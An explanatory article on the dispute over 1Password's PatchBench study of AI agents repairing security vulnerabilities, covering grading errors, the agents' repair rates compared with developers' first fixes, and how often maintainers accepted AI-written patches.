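Trail of Bits doesn't give the share of complete repairs under the better conditions, which is the figure a defender would most want. 1Password graded about 1,580 of the 6,080 patches as complete repairs. If all of these had come from the 3,067 attempts under the better conditions, the rate would be only 52%. If the grades are right, the true rate is lower, because some of the other attempts also succeeded.

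Part of the gap also comes from the instructions. Trail of Bits points out that agents with a working exploit were told to stop once their patch defeated it, but the graders then looked for routes the exploit didn't use. PatchBench's agents were in a similar position.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. 1Password sells security products and used the study to launch its research team. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI, which makes one of the two models. They work together on Patch the Planet, a programme that uses agents to repair open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised one of its patches.

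### Errors in the grading

The two models that wrote the patches also graded them. Each model graded every patch, starting a fresh session when the patch was its own, and the researchers averaged the two grades.

Trail of Bits reports that human reviewers also graded some of the patches. When choosing among five outcomes, they agreed with a model's grade of its own patch in 65.9% of cases. They agreed more often, in 87.7% of cases, on whether the patch had fixed the original bug. The two models assigned different outcomes to 36.8% of the patches.

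Some grading errors made the patches look better than they were. The reference fix for the Linux vulnerability contained an off-by-one error, which the kernel's maintainers later corrected. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), notes that 248 of 783 Linux patches repeated the error and that the graders caught it in only 24. The graders found new vulnerabilities in 4.5% of all patches. Adding the 224 they missed would raise this to about 8%. If all 224 had counted as complete repairs, removing them would lower the complete-repair rate from 26.0% to about 22%.

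About 40% of the Chrome patches that used the right general design moved the use-after-free into another function instead of removing it, and the graders wrongly accepted many of these as complete repairs.

At least one grading error lowered scores instead of raising them. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the ActiveMQ grades penalised a change in behaviour that a correct fix should make.

The researchers reported the main errors in their own paper, so Ottenheimer goes too far in calling the study disinformation because of them. The errors do make the 26.0% figure imprecise, but the known errors in the Linux and Chrome grades made the models look better than they were, so they give no reason to think the agents did much better than reported.

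### How often developers get the first fix wrong

Trail of Bits also objects that a failure rate for agents means little without one for people. It examined the first fixes that its clients' developers proposed for 2,265 vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026. These developers maintained the software, had detailed reports of the problems and knew that an expert would check their work. Even so, 283 of their fixes (12.5%) did not fully resolve the vulnerability. The true rate may be higher, because some clients corrected mistakes after an informal conversation, before the formal review.

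The developers' 12.5% isn't directly comparable with the agents' results, as Trail of Bits says. The developers worked on a wide range of reported problems, while the agents worked on six vulnerabilities with complex fixes.

A person and an agent made the same mistake on one bug. The web server freenginx lets developers write parts of their site in Perl, and Perl could destroy a callback (a function saved to run later) before the server used it. An agent working under a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that kept the callback alive longer. The maintainer rejected that patch and wrote another that covered all three vulnerable code paths, including one the agent's patch had missed.

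But both patches introduced a new crash. When a request timed out, freenginx shut it down before releasing the callback. Releasing the callback could trigger Perl code that still needed the request, which crashed the server process. Foreseeing this required looking beyond the original bug to what happens when a request ends early.

### 1Password's answer

1Password updated its account on 26 October 2026 without naming Trail of Bits. Hoodlet, one of the paper's three authors, did not take part in the update. The company kept the 26.0% figure but now explains at the start that the figure includes attempts with incorrect information. It also reports separately that 31% of patches were complete repairs when all the guidance was correct, compared with 15% when information about the cause or the fix was wrong.

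This partly answers the objection about wrong instructions. If correct guidance raises the rate by only five points, the misleading prompts explain little of the low score. However, Ottenheimer quotes the original paper's figures as 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% and the 31% can't describe the same set of attempts, and 1Password doesn't explain the difference, so correct guidance may matter more than the update suggests.

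In response to the other objections, the company concedes that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce, and suggests testing next whether stronger verification would change the results. It did not rerun the experiment or correct the grades, but it has released all 6,480 patches so that others can check them.

1Password also asked the two model developers for comment, and Anthropic replied that agents now write patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended running patches instead of only inspecting them, and having experts do the final review for now.

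### The OpenSSF guide

In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Wheeler draws on both sides of the dispute. He reports the 26.0% figure but stresses that it applies to complex vulnerabilities, a condition that news summaries often left out. He also repeats the complaints about wrong instructions and banned testing, but considers the 86% figure far too generous as a measure of repair because blocking an exploit is not a full fix.

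Wheeler concludes from the PatchBench results that developers shouldn't assume an AI system can correctly fix every vulnerability. He thinks these systems can be especially good at fixes that change only a few neighbouring lines, once someone tells them what to fix, and are weakest on complex fixes.

This reading is reasonable, but Wheeler doesn't mention that PatchBench is also a selective sample, limited to off-stack bugs. The cases in both of his main sources are therefore harder than those a typical maintainer would face.

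Wheeler also reports an argument from Mierczuk and colleagues that anyone who understands a vulnerability well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. If so, an agent that is usually wrong saves no work on complex bugs. The argument is weaker for simple bugs, where an agent is more often right and a reviewer has less to check.

### Patches that maintainers have accepted

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme to find or repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The table gives the latest available count for each, with CodeRover-S for comparison.

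| Programme | Date | Accepted or fixed | Number submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRover-S | April 2026 | 5 patches merged | 9 |
| Google's CodeMender | October 2025 | 72 fixes accepted | Not given |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | 22 May 2026 | 97 vulnerabilities patched | No count of patches |
| Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak | 14 September 2026 | 126 pull requests merged | 240 |

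CodeMender is Google DeepMind's agent for repairing vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2025) quotes its developers as saying that they had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google DeepMind (2025) said that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it and that projects had accepted "many" of them. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of patches submitted.

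Google has since extended CodeMender to memory errors in C and C++ projects, the kind of crash that most repair benchmarks use. In July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would attach the agent's patches to its reports of these errors. CodeMender checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. Many wrong patches on PatchBench would have passed checks like these, so the additional review by Google engineers during the trial period is very important. A week before the OSS-Fuzz announcement, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) announced in *Now in preview* that Google was offering CodeMender to its cloud customers. Neither announcement includes a count of accepted patches.

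Openwall (2026) quotes Project Glasswing figures from Anthropic's public dashboard, which listed 1,596 vulnerabilities that the company had disclosed in 281 projects by 22 May. To Anthropic's knowledge, 97 of these had been patched. That count includes patches regardless of who wrote them, so it doesn't show how many AI-written patches maintainers accepted. The remaining 94% aren't necessarily failed repairs, since maintainers may not have had time to act on many of the reports.

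Patch the Planet provides much better data. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) after the first week, and OpenAI said the programme had merged dozens of patches. By September, Trail of Bits had counted 240 pull requests and followed what happened to each one. Maintainers had merged 126, closed 60 and left 54 open, so they had accepted 68% of the pull requests they had decided on.

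Maintainers took the security fix as Trail of Bits had proposed it in 91 of the 126 merged pull requests. They repaired or extended it before merging in 33, and the records for the other two are unclear. So maintainers accepted about half of the 186 decided submissions without changing the fix.

Most of the other 60 were closed for reasons that had little to do with quality. Maintainers explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds, but they replaced or reimplemented 36, and some of those may also have been faulty, as the freenginx patch was.

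Trail of Bits also checked about 33,500 later commits in the same projects for damage from its merged patches. It found at least 15 bugs that the patches had introduced, ten of which affected how a program worked, but no exploitable vulnerabilities. Acceptance by maintainers doesn't prove that a patch is right. In go-jose, a library for encrypting and signing data, they merged a crash fix that exposed an older gap in the library's checks. The library then accepted some encrypted messages whose key length didn't match the stated algorithm.

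The 68% also reflects the work of both agents and engineers, because Trail of Bits' engineers directed the agents and checked the patches before submitting them. CodeRover-S shows how much such filtering can affect the success rate. Its five merged patches are 56% of the nine that the researchers submitted, but only 15% of the 33 that stopped a crash and 11% of the 45 bugs they tried.
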